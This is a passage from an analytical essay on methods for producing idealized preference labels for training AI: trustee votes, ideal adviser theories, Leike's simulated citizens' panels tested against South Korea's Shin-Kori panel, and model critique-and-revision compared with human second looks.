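A reward model trained on such votes would treat the drift as a stronger preference. GPT-4o's delegates voted for more immigration 66% of the time and its trustees 98%. That difference would widen the gap in the reward model's scores from about 0.7 to 3.9.

### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

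The votes for and against GMOs suggest a mundane explanation for some of this. A trustee prompt asks what a proposal would do for the voter, and a model may simply generate more arguments for passing proposals than for rejecting them. The detailed results are consistent with this. Trustee votes moved towards the default in all 35 combinations of model and contested statement where the default is yes, but in only 26 of the 45 where it is no, including none of the nine involving GPT-4o mini.

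Averaging over the paired wordings should roughly cancel the effect of saying yes too readily. That habit raises support for both increasing immigration and limiting it, so it moves votes toward a pro-immigration default on the first wording and away from it on the second. Each model's defaults are consistent across both wordings on seven topics (abortion, healthcare, sex education, meat, immigration, pensions and housing). When the two wordings are averaged on these topics, agreement with the default still rises by 26 points for GPT-4o, 20 for Claude Sonnet, 18 for Claude Haiku and 11 for GPT-4o mini, so the habit doesn't explain the drift, although it does distort particular votes.

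Writing "long-term" into a prompt may change more than the time horizon a model considers. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* compared a Claude model's advice on 35 shareholder proposals with the votes of ISS, a firm that advises investors. With the right prompt, the two agreed on over 90% of the proposals, but small changes to the prompt, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", could disrupt that agreement.

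### Steering, or a fair view of the voter's interests

If a prompt about Maria's interests produces a label closer to the model's default stance than a prompt about her opinions does, the obvious explanation is that more of the label comes from the model and less from Maria. This would be direct evidence of steering, which is better than most of the evidence on the other methods. In the moral graph trial, for example, researchers could only suspect that GPT-4's stories favoured some values, because nobody had measured its preferences separately. Here the researchers recorded the model's default stance first and could then see the labels move towards it.

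Simulated debates show a similar drift, even though the agents in them don't consider what is good for the voter. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), which mainly reports results from GPT-3.5, a partisan agent gave up much of its position when the model's own stance was on the other side. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican agents moved towards neutral while Democrat agents stayed relatively stable. The problem persists in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of simulated citizens ended up close together wherever they started.

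But the trustee votes may also be right about what benefits these people. Several of the contested policies would materially benefit the voter, such as through a pension, housing or a higher minimum wage, and low-income profiles shifted more than rich ones. The paper's other worked example is Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o scores a universal pension at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. These seem like reasonable estimates of what the money would do for her. The same policy could be good for both Margaret and society, and then the trustee and default votes would match without either having influenced the other.

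The minimum wage results give this explanation some support. Claude Sonnet opposes an increase by default, so drift towards that default should have lowered support, but support among its trustees rose from 64% to 72%. This suggests that the scores respond to the voter's finances, though it is only one case and a single yes or no is a crude measure of a model's leanings.

It works less well for policies that don't benefit the voter financially. As a trustee, GPT-4o supported eating less meat for the sake of the environment on behalf of practically every voter, up from 69% as a delegate. Some of the voters might become healthier or care about the climate, but it is hard to believe that this serves practically all of 100 such different people.

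Perhaps informed people do converge, and the models' predictions of their views are correct. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers the best evidence for this. It uses results from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, questions experts, discusses the issues and then answers again. In a separate experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six language models, either about the same 65 proposals or about travel. Those who discussed the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as the citizens in the polls, while those who discussed travel did not. So a model's influence can resemble that of good information, although Hewitt and colleagues warn that the two may work through quite different mechanisms.

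The parties converged much more in the trustee study than in those polls, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the trustee study, the gap between the two parties' agreement with the default fell from 73 percentage points to 24. The questions were different, and shares of votes can swing more than average opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three deliberative polls, also found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

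Some of the apparent drift towards the default may also be a correction of the delegate's stereotype. Claude's prediction of Maria's vote relies heavily on her party, and real Republicans with ailing parents probably differ more than such predictions suggest. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether either kind of vote is accurate, because the voters are invented.

The models' own leanings very probably influence trustee votes, but we can't tell from the study how much. One test would be to have a model with the opposite defaults score the same biographies. If its trustee votes leaned the other way, the defaults would be responsible. Votes that matched the present ones would greatly strengthen the case that trustee votes reflect people's real interests.

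### The ideal adviser

Philosophers have long tried to define a person's good in terms of what she would want if she knew more. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service compares such accounts with the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of observer in certain conditions. Similarly, on these accounts of a person's good, something is good for Nora if it would look good to her once she was well informed.

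Peter Railton refined this account in 1986. Suppose Nora were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and reasoned without mistakes. In his version, Nora's good is what this informed Nora would want the actual Nora to want. That can differ from what the informed Nora would want for herself, because the two need different things. The informed Nora would have no use for a book about caring for the sick, since she already knows what is in it, but she might well want the actual Nora to read it. Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal adviser theories because the informed self acts as an adviser.

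A trustee prompt has the same aim but leaves out the adviser. The model scores "overall well-being" directly, without describing a better-informed Maria or working out what she would want for herself. One prompt lists the financial, social, personal and professional aspects of well-being. The model's role is closer to that of Burke's representative than to that of Railton's informed self. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes theories of what is good from methods of approximating it, and a trustee prompt could be at most one of those methods.

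Railton's critics doubt that there is anything to approximate. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because our limitations help shape how we value things and full information would remove them. Someone may love life in her village partly because she has never thought of leaving. An adviser who also knows city life from the inside can't feel what she feels, and so can't compare the two lives fairly from one point of view. Connie Rosati (1995) likewise doubts that a single informed viewpoint could take in all the lives a person might lead, because what someone appreciates depends on her character, and learning about so many lives would change that character.

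The best reply to this objection is to ask less of the adviser. To vote, Maria needs to know what would happen to her costs, her taxes and her parents' care. She can learn this without becoming someone else or ranking every life she could lead. It doesn't matter that no single viewpoint is correct if several reasonable ways of informing her lead to the same advice. If the advice differs, her good may be indeterminate, and the developer should leave the label out. Trustee votes are worst suited to such cases, because the formula always returns a yes or a no. The developer should be cautious with Maria's scores, since the answer depends on whether α is above or below 0.5.

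Rosati's other objection is about authority. Even if a perfectly informed Nora existed, the actual Nora could ask why she should defer to that version of herself. The informed Nora has had experiences that changed what she cares about, and the actual Nora may not admire the result. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways of idealizing a person, including giving her all relevant information, removing her biases, and letting different perspectives argue or vote until they settle. These methods could produce different advisers, and Nora couldn't work out which one to listen to just by getting more information.

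Beaulieu (1997) defends the informed-self theory against Rosati, whose criticism, as he describes it, is that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. He replies that her ideals are among her motives. If Nora wants to become less anxious and more generous, the process that informs her should start from that wish, and the adviser then speaks for the person Nora is trying to be. This seems to me the right fix when we know the person's ideals. It also makes the method more demanding, since a biography must include what someone hopes to become as well as what she earns and how she votes.

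Authority could also come from Nora's own response. If she hears the advice and the reasons for it and accepts it, she no longer has to defer to anyone. She could still accept bad advice, but a score that a model computes in her absence doesn't even have her acceptance.

### What a trustee label may claim

A trustee label can reasonably be read as advice about someone's interests. Maria's label means that a model read her biography, gave most weight to the long term, and judged that universal healthcare would be good for her. Such advice can be useful, and other people can check some of it. For example, Claude's main reason is the cost of care for Maria's elderly parents, but it doesn't mention that nearly all Americans over 65 already have public insurance through Medicare, so the long-term score of 70 may be too high.

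The same label doesn't predict what Maria would conclude after reflection, because the prompt doesn't request that prediction. Maria could accept every score and still vote no because she thinks governments shouldn't run healthcare, even when she would benefit. People often vote for reasons other than their own benefit. *LLM Voting* (2024), which compared models with human voters on how to spend a public budget, found that giving the models personas made them more self-interested than the humans. A procedure that converts personal benefit directly into a vote overstates self-interest by design.

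A Republican and a Democrat with the same illness and income could quite plausibly benefit from the same pension. It is much less plausible that both would come to support it after thinking about it for a week, since they disagreed partly about what governments should do. Strong convergence between parties is therefore little reason to doubt a trustee label as advice, but it is a strong reason to doubt the label as a prediction of what the person would support after deliberation.

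A developer who wants to predict what Maria would decide once she had the facts would have to ask the model for that prediction, then check how well such answers match those of real people. Fulay and colleagues suggest a related study of whether people endorse trustee reasoning once they know its trade-offs.

Consent matters even if the advice is good. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, responds to concerns about paternalism by proposing that users choose how far an assistant pushes back, see brief reasons when it does, and be able to override it. The paper acknowledges that some paternalism would remain. Maria could refuse a trustee's advice in such a conversation, but she can't override a label already in a training set. If a developer has only the model's scores, they should record them in the dataset as advice, along with the weight on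 the long term that produced the vote.

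## Simulated citizens' panels and the test against a real panel in South Korea

Fulay and colleagues couldn't check their trustees' votes because they had invented the voters. A developer who uses a language model to simulate a real citizens' panel can compare the result with what the panel's members concluded, because organisers often survey them before and after they deliberate. Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls, which are one kind of citizens' panel.

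Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) described how simulated panels could help train AI systems. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, but he published the proposal on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, as his own idea, not company policy. He presented it as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

### Training a model on recorded deliberations

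Leike separates aligning an assistant with one person's preferences, so that it suits that person, from deciding what it may help with and how it behaves by default. The latter decisions affect every user. In 2023, OpenAI employees wrote the content rules for its models and often disagreed about the details. Leike worried that without a better process, commercial incentives would determine such rules.

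A citizens' panel would be a better process, but a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. A panel could write general principles for an AI system, but it couldn't apply them to every example in a training set. Leike wanted simulated panels to apply the principles. He estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, cost about 200 times less than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage. One dollar would therefore pay for a discussion that would take people tens of hours.

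The developer first collects questions about values, such as how a chatbot should reply when someone asks about abortion. Paid reviewers search chatbot conversations for sensitive topics, borderline cases under the content rules, and default behaviour people might object to. They skip mathematics and most factual questions.

People from varied backgrounds then deliberate on these questions while the developer records the discussion. An AI assistant writes a neutral briefing, answers factual questions and can help participants understand one another, but takes no side. Each participant also writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and firmest moral convictions. Leike prefers this to a demographic profile because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

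Next, the developer fine-tunes a language model on the recordings so that, given a participant's background, it imitates how that person deliberated. To answer a new question, the developer gives several copies of the model different backgrounds, has them deliberate, and combines their conclusions. The copies could talk until they reach a compromise, or they could vote. Leike also considers quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on issues they care about, each at a higher price than the last. A developer can prevent simulated voters from secretly trading votes, which real voters might do.

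Leike imagined, for example, a button next to each ChatGPT reply for challenging it. Pressing it would start a simulated panel on whether the reply was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data.

### Leike's safeguards and doubts

Leike did not want simulated panels to replace democratic decisions, and thought real people should take part in every important one. He also wanted developers to keep comparing the simulations with real people. This comparison works only if the backgrounds in the prompts belong to people who could deliberate themselves, so he advised against relying entirely on invented backgrounds.

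Leike considered three ways to measure how well the model imitates its participants. The usual training loss depends too much on exact wording to be informative. Participants could rate how well the model represents their values and reasoning, but such ratings call for caution because Wu's annotators defended choices they had never made. The third way is to check whether a simulated panel reaches the same decisions as a real one. He thought this came closest to measuring what matters, but it is also the most expensive because it requires running a real panel.

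Another of his checks is to run the simulation again with different members and see how much the result changes. This would show whether a few unusual members had decided the outcome. But if the model's own tendencies determine the outcome, changing the members will make little difference, and the result will look more robust than it is.

Leike acknowledged that language models reproduce stereotypes, that most people would have no part in the process, and that nobody could be held responsible when a decision turns out badly. He also thought it technically hard to simulate people changing their minds. In his view, the models of 2023 could learn from new material in a prompt, but not as deeply as a person who discusses a difficult subject at length.

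That last difficulty is central to idealized labels, and Leike saw a further one. Simulated people would need to be well informed to make good decisions, but real people's values tend to change as they become better educated. He had no method for making the simulated people smarter while keeping their values fixed. His proposal therefore aims to represent the values people have now, without extrapolating them. When those values change, the developer would record new deliberations and train the model again. Leike accepted that the AI system would then make moral progress no faster than people do.

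### Whether a simulated panel could have authority

Some scholars of deliberative democracy have since argued for more limited uses in which people would still make the decisions. For example, facilitators could practise on simulated discussions, and officials in the first days of an epidemic could use them to draft a list of the arguments and tradeoffs before asking the public for comments.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to what Leike had in mind. One of its methods for controlling what an AI system values is a simulated citizens' assembly. It also reports that the value systems of language models converge as the models get larger. If so, agreement among several large models isn't independent evidence that they have simulated a public correctly.

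*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) raises an objection that would apply even to an accurate simulation. Parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and not only for the decisions they produce, so automating them loses something. People who have unequal power and disagree deeply also need fair and transparent procedures for reconciling their interests. The paper argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions but supports some uses of them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* makes a related criticism of proposals that use democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without any real accountability.

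This objection is strong when a panel sets rules for everybody, because people who had no say have a reason to reject those rules. It matters less for a single label that is supposed to record what Nora would conclude about Daniel. That label isn't a rule that anyone has to follow, so the main question is whether it is true. But a developer who trains an assistant on millions of these labels is also deciding how the assistant treats everybody else, so the objection applies again.

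A survey of about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, gives some idea of whether people would accept conclusions they disagree with. Respondents imagined a future society in which everyone is well educated, well-meaning and much smarter than the smartest people today. They then judged seven ways of arriving at a good social policy, including democracy, thinking for a long time and a debate between experts. When asked to assume that the outcome contradicted their own view on abortion, they still rated six of the seven favourably on average.

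People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most of the respondents expected these methods to move society towards their own opinions. More importantly, the questions did not mention AI. Respondents approved of reflection by wise people, and that approval extends to a simulated panel only if it correctly predicts what such people would conclude.

### What the simulated citizens thought before the debate

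Jang and colleagues tested whether current models can make such predictions. They gave an existing model a citizen's profile and asked it to play that person, which is cheaper and more common than fine-tuning a model on recorded deliberations, the method Leike proposed. They argue that a simulated public must meet two conditions. The agents must start with opinions like those of the people they represent, and what the agents say to one another must affect what they conclude.

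The researchers built agents from 640 synthetic profiles of Koreans, each with demographic details and a short life story. They asked the agents eight questions from two Korean national surveys, with a choice of two positions on each. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and they repeated the tests with five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The first condition failed, because GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap was 41 points with no profile and 30 with only sex, age, education and region, so adding life stories to the profiles did not reduce it. The agents also did poorly at reproducing which groups hold which opinions. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, and the agents reversed the real difference in 51 and matched it in 49.

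The agents were also too much alike. The researchers compared pairs matched on sex, age group, education and region, using three questions with eight or nine options. Pairs of people gave the same first and second choices between 4% and 8% of the time, while pairs of agents did so 46% or 47% of the time. This is a serious problem for individual labels, which are supposed to capture the differences between people within a group.

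These results suggest that adding more words to a profile is not enough. They don't refute Leike's idea that a page of autobiography would help, because the life stories came from a model and didn't reflect any real person's opinions.

### Debates and sealed monologues

For the debates, the researchers put six agents in each room, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences. Each agent also privately chose one of the two positions before the debate and after each round.

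Over the three rounds, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. If a room starts three against three and everyone on one side switches, that is 50%. For example, practically every agent that had initially wanted the state to support families through tax benefits rather than cash switched to cash. Real people seem much more stubborn, at least by their own account. More than 80% of the respondents in the American survey thought they were unlikely to change their minds in the next ten years on the moral questions they were asked about.

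Jang and colleagues tested whether the agents had persuaded one another, as a reader of the transcripts would probably conclude. They ran the same agents in sealed monologues, where each agent spoke as many times as before and gave the same private answers but could see only its own earlier turns. Most of the changes should have disappeared if other agents' arguments had caused them.

They did not disappear. The table gives the results for GPT-6-sol on the seven questions with enough agents on both sides. The first three columns of figures show the percentages that chose the position named on the left. The last two columns show the average number of agents, out of six, that held that position at the end.

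| Position | Korean public | Model without a profile | Agents before debate | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 100% | 90% | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 18% | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 1% | 97% | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Solar and wind before recycling technology | 51% | 100% | 12% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
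| More childcare before better curricula | 58% | 100% | 79% | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56% | 0% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 53% | 49% | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, whose 90% interval ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

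The other agents did have some influence, which the averages partly hide. Room by room, GPT-6-sol's debates differed from the monologues by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of this came from the question about penalties, on which the agents were most evenly divided at the start, so what other agents say may matter when the model has no strong tendency of its own. On the remaining questions, a discussion among six agents produced roughly the same result as six separate monologues.

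People can change their minds by thinking alone, and Nora might do so over a week, so a change of mind in a monologue isn't always suspect. But the other five members of a simulated panel are supposed to raise considerations she would not have thought of, and here they hardly affected the outcome.

### Where the debates drift

The trustee votes drifted towards the model's default stance, and earlier studies of simulated debates found similar movement. The results in the table don't fit this description neatly, because the model's stance depended on whether it was given a profile. GPT-6-sol almost never put climate adaptation first without a profile but nearly always did with one, and the debates ended almost unanimously in favour. Profiles also reversed the answer on solar and wind, but in the opposite direction, and the debates again ended on the side that most agents had chosen at the start.

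So the debates moved towards the side that most agents with full profiles had chosen beforehand, which is sometimes the opposite of the answer the model gives without a persona. That side isn't simply the model's idea of what a typical Korean would choose, either. When the prompt said only that it was a South Korean citizen, GPT-6-sol put climate adaptation first just 19% of the time, and solar and wind first every time. A developer who measured only the model's answers without a persona would have predicted the wrong winner on both climate questions. The agents' answers don't resemble those of the Korean public on either question. The public is split 70 to 30 on adaptation and almost evenly on solar and wind.

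Random variation is one possible explanation for the drift. On lopsided questions, few agents take the minority side. Only 3% of the 640 agents, or about 19, preferred the energy transition, and some of them may have given that answer by chance. Those agents would tend to give the majority answer when the researchers asked again.

Jang and colleagues checked this by repeating the private question three more times without letting the agents speak. With GPT-6-sol, 16% of the answers changed, and the other models ranged from 5% to 30%, which is a lot for a temperature of zero. Yet the rooms stayed close to an even split. Unlike repeating the question, having an agent write a few sentences and read them back was enough to produce the drift.

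### One line that stops the agents from changing sides

The agents may not have changed their minds at all. In the ordinary debate, the software never gives an agent its answer from the first private survey. An agent that chose cash benefits in the survey and tax benefits later would be answering the same question a second time, and may never have held a belief for an argument to change.

Jang and colleagues therefore ran the debates again and added one line to each agent's first speaking prompt, telling it which side it supported. This reduced the share of agents that changed sides from between 40% and 49%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 15%. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening statement worked about as well.

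The agents seem to keep their positions because they can see their own earlier statements. In a separate run, the researchers had agents open by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched. When the researchers then hid each agent's own turns from it while asking for its private answer, 47% switched. None did when the researchers instead hid the turns of another agent on the same side.

The study can't show why. An agent might be trying to stay consistent with what it has said, it might have persuaded itself by producing reasons, or it might just be treating the line about its position as an instruction. The last possibility is the most awkward for a simulation, because the agent's behavior would then not show how firmly anyone holds a belief.

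A developer simulating Nora could get either result by including or omitting this line, even though the real Nora and the arguments stay the same. Suppose her profile includes her first choice, reply A, and the other agents argue for B. If the prompt restates her choice, the simulated Nora will probably defend A through every round, and the label will appear stable under further reflection. If the prompt omits the line, she may well switch to B, and the developer could report that good arguments changed her mind.

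Reading the transcripts would not expose the problem. Two language models from other developers scored the debates on standard measures of deliberation, such as respect and whether a speaker responds to others. Rooms where no agent changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for rooms where 47% of agents did. Agents in the rooms where no one changed sides also responded to each other more often and gave reasons for both sides more often. The monologues scored slightly higher than the debates for how well speakers justified their views, though two human raters barely agreed with each other on this measure.

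Leike counted transparency as an advantage of his proposal because anyone could read a discussion and see whether it represented their views. Readers can still find false claims and missing arguments that way, but even a thoughtful discussion doesn't show whether anything in it affected the verdict.

### The Shin-Kori panel

The simulated policy debates had no real counterpart, so Jang and colleagues also simulated a panel that had met. In 2017, South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, or halt the project. The organisers surveyed them before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session.

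The committee in charge had released the individual records of the first survey. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from records chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sexes and ages. They gave each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors.

The agents gave a first answer, then read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. The case for resuming included the 1.6 trillion won already spent and the country's need for reliable electricity. The case for halting included recent earthquakes and the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres of the site. The agents then debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the share that favoured resuming, among those who took a side.

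| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After monologue | Discussion with real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
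| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was very narrow. The simulated public's first answers also varied widely by model, from 29% to 89%. As in the policy debates, the monologues ended fairly close to the discussions, within 9 points.

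The direction in which opinion moves matters as well as where it ends up. After the information stage, support among the GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash agents was within a few points of support in the real panel, but it had fallen to that level while support in the panel had risen. A developer who looked only at that stage might have been satisfied with both models.

The researchers also compared groups of real respondents, divided by sex, age, region or party, whose first answers differed by more than 5 points. Depending on the model, the agents got the direction of the difference right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, far better than on the policy questions. So the models could infer something about a person's view of nuclear power from a profile that included her party and age. Their estimates of each group's level of support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

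The poll is well known, so the models might also have memorized its result. When the researchers asked them directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. But memorization should have brought the simulations closer to the real result, and they erred in the opposite direction. Jang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a fictional name for the plant and without the real names of nearby places. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away. Changing the names lowered GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming from 45% to 19%.

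### Undecided citizens and borrowed answers

The real panel's figures show almost no change in 2017 because they leave out undecided members. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The deliberation led many undecided members to choose a side, and they split in about the same proportions as those who had already decided.

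The simulations also handled indecision poorly. When the researchers gave the agents an undecided option at the start, between 11% and 67% took it, depending on the model. After the debate, none of GPT-6-sol's agents were undecided, but 27% of Claude-Haiku's still were. This matters to developers who want labels for difficult questions, because any label that picks an option for a person who can't decide is wrong.

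Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered produced the best final results. With five of the six models, a majority of agents then favoured resuming, as in the real panel. But the agents mostly copied the answers they were told. After reading the summaries, and before being told, 30% to 49% of them had given a different answer from their counterpart's first one. Between 88% and 100% of those agents ended up switching to their counterpart's side.

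Copying works well here because the balance of opinion in the real panel was almost the same at the end as at the beginning. A program that repeated each person's first answer, without a language model, would have predicted 57.0% for a panel that ended at 59.2%. It would fail on a panel whose members changed their minds, and such panels are where simulated deliberation would be most useful.

### The same argument under four names

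Another experiment used the Shin-Kori agents to find out what makes a simulated person switch positions. Each agent received an argument against the position it held after reading the summaries. The wording was the same every time, but the prompt attributed the argument to another participant, an expert, the agent's own last turn, or nobody.

When the prompt attributed the argument to the agent itself, 81% to 93% of agents switched to the side the argument supported. The share was 36% to 91% when the prompt named no source, 15% to 76% when it named an expert, and 10% to 57% when it named another participant. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched when the prompt presented the argument as their own, and 18% switched when it presented the same words as a fellow citizen's.

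Even the 18% may overstate the effect of hearing from a fellow citizen. In the policy debates, asking the models the same question again changed between 5% and 30% of their answers. In five of the six models, fewer than 20% of the agents switched after reading another participant's argument, so some of those switches probably had nothing to do with the argument.

The result for an agent's own words is understandable, because the prompt contained no record of the agent's earlier answer. If a model has five facts about a citizen and one statement that the citizen supposedly just made, the statement is the best evidence of what she thinks, so following it is a sensible way to play the part. But the model has then inferred which character it is playing, without anyone being persuaded.

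Wu's swapped choices showed that people are susceptible to this too. Jang and colleagues didn't run the experiment with human participants, so we can't say how much more the models depend on attribution than people do. But the simulated verdict often depended more on who the prompt said had made a statement than on the statement's content.

### From a panel to one person's label

All of these comparisons are between groups. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could not check whether any agent reached the same conclusion as its real counterpart. The people behind the 498 records were not necessarily on the panel, because the researchers drew them from the larger first survey to match the panel's composition.

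A simulation can match a panel's total and still get many individual labels wrong. If one had ended at 59.2% for resuming, like the panel, but had assigned its answers at random, its labels would have matched the panelists' answers only about 52% of the time (0.592² + 0.408²). A wrong total does limit how many labels can be right. DeepSeek's agents ended at 30.6%. If each had represented one panelist, at least 28.6% of their labels would have been wrong, though the rest could all have been right.

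The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage in some respects. They had only five facts about each person, whereas Leike would have given the model a page or two in each person's own words and trained it on how people deliberate. The real panel also had three days with experts, questions and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three rounds of a few sentences each. These differences make it hard to say which part of the real event the simulation failed to reproduce.

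Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning at length about its profile might help an agent stay in character more consistently, or the extra text it produced might influence it, but the study didn't test these possibilities.

None of this lets us infer a change in the person from a change in the transcript. Any developer who simulates Nora in a discussion can fairly easily run the sealed monologue as a control. If the simulated Nora ends up choosing B with or without the others, their arguments are not the reason for her label. Running the prompt with and without her first choice will show whether her apparent firmness depends on that one sentence. A label could pass both checks and still be wrong about her, but one that fails them shouldn't go into a dataset as the result of deliberation.

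This work does not test Leike's full proposal. A test would require recordings of real people deliberating on many questions, with each person's answers before and after. The developer could fine-tune a model on most of the recordings, hold out some questions, and compare the model's conclusion for each person on those questions with the person's own. It would make sense to include questions on which many people changed their minds, so that a model that repeated their first answers would score badly.

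Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider. In GPT-6-sol's debates, agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons on both sides. The researchers have not validated this use either, because the surveys record opinions but not the arguments behind them. For Nora, the simulated panel would list objections to reply A, and she would judge their merit. She could also add what she learned while nursing her mother, which the panel could not know.

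## Model critique and revision in place of an annotator's second look

Simulated panels need several agents and rounds of discussion. A simpler procedure uses one model, which makes a judgment, criticises it and then judges again. An annotator with more time might do something similar. She could pick reply A, reread both replies, notice that the warm tone had swayed her, and then change her answer or keep it. A model can supply this second look for every record in a dataset.

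The procedure goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a request, criticises the answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels. A developer can combine the two stages by having the model criticise and revise a label.

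### One cycle on Nora's comparison

Suppose the model receives Daniel's question, both replies, and Nora's choice of reply A, which she made because she thinks a friend should be on Daniel's side. The developer asks the model to criticize her judgment using the principle "prefer the reply that better serves the user's long-term interests". The model writes that Nora rewarded warmth, that resigning is hard to undo, and that family leave might let Daniel look after his father and keep his job. It then changes the label to B, which the developer stores as the idealized label.

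The critique is sensible, and Nora might accept it, but it contains no new information about her or Daniel. The model already had both replies and the principle, and could have chosen B without reading her answer. The choice also depended heavily on the principle. If the developer had written "respect the user's own judgment", the same model might have kept A.

### The same second pass for people and models

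*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared how people and models use a second look. Each participant or model answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and a short explanation of that answer, and either kept or changed the answer. In the main comparison, the earlier answer was their own. They received no further information.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, annotators read 908 film reviews and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanied each one. In the second, they saw 709 maths questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and picked which of four rationales led to that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events in a text. Each task had about 10 to 15 human annotators, who were English speakers in India without special expertise. The table gives scores before and after the second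 pass.

| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Maths rationales (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
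| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, by 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.7% of their first score. On the film ratings, which Tao and colleagues treat as the subjective task, every model got worse, by 5.1% (Mistral-Large) to 29.2% (Claude-3.5-Sonnet). The models hardly changed on the other two tasks. A majority vote of the five models improved by 4.5% and 3.9% on those two tasks but got 7.3% worse on the film ratings.

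The average person started with a larger error on the films than any of the models, so had more room to improve. After the second pass, people and models were about level. The larger starting error can't be the whole explanation, because the three best annotators started with an error of 1.60, almost the same as Claude-3.5-Sonnet, and still improved by 24.8%. Some of the human gain may have come from seeing a second opinion. The study's agreement statistics for the second pass combine people who revised their own answers with people who revised someone else's, and the averages above may do the same.

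The prompt probably accounts for some of the models' losses. The models had to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which the prompt's printed wording attributes to "another annotator", even though in this comparison the model had written it. That attribution could matter, because Jang and colleagues' agents responded very differently to the same argument depending on who it was attributed to. In a control on the film task, Tao and colleagues told models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then revised much less often, and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

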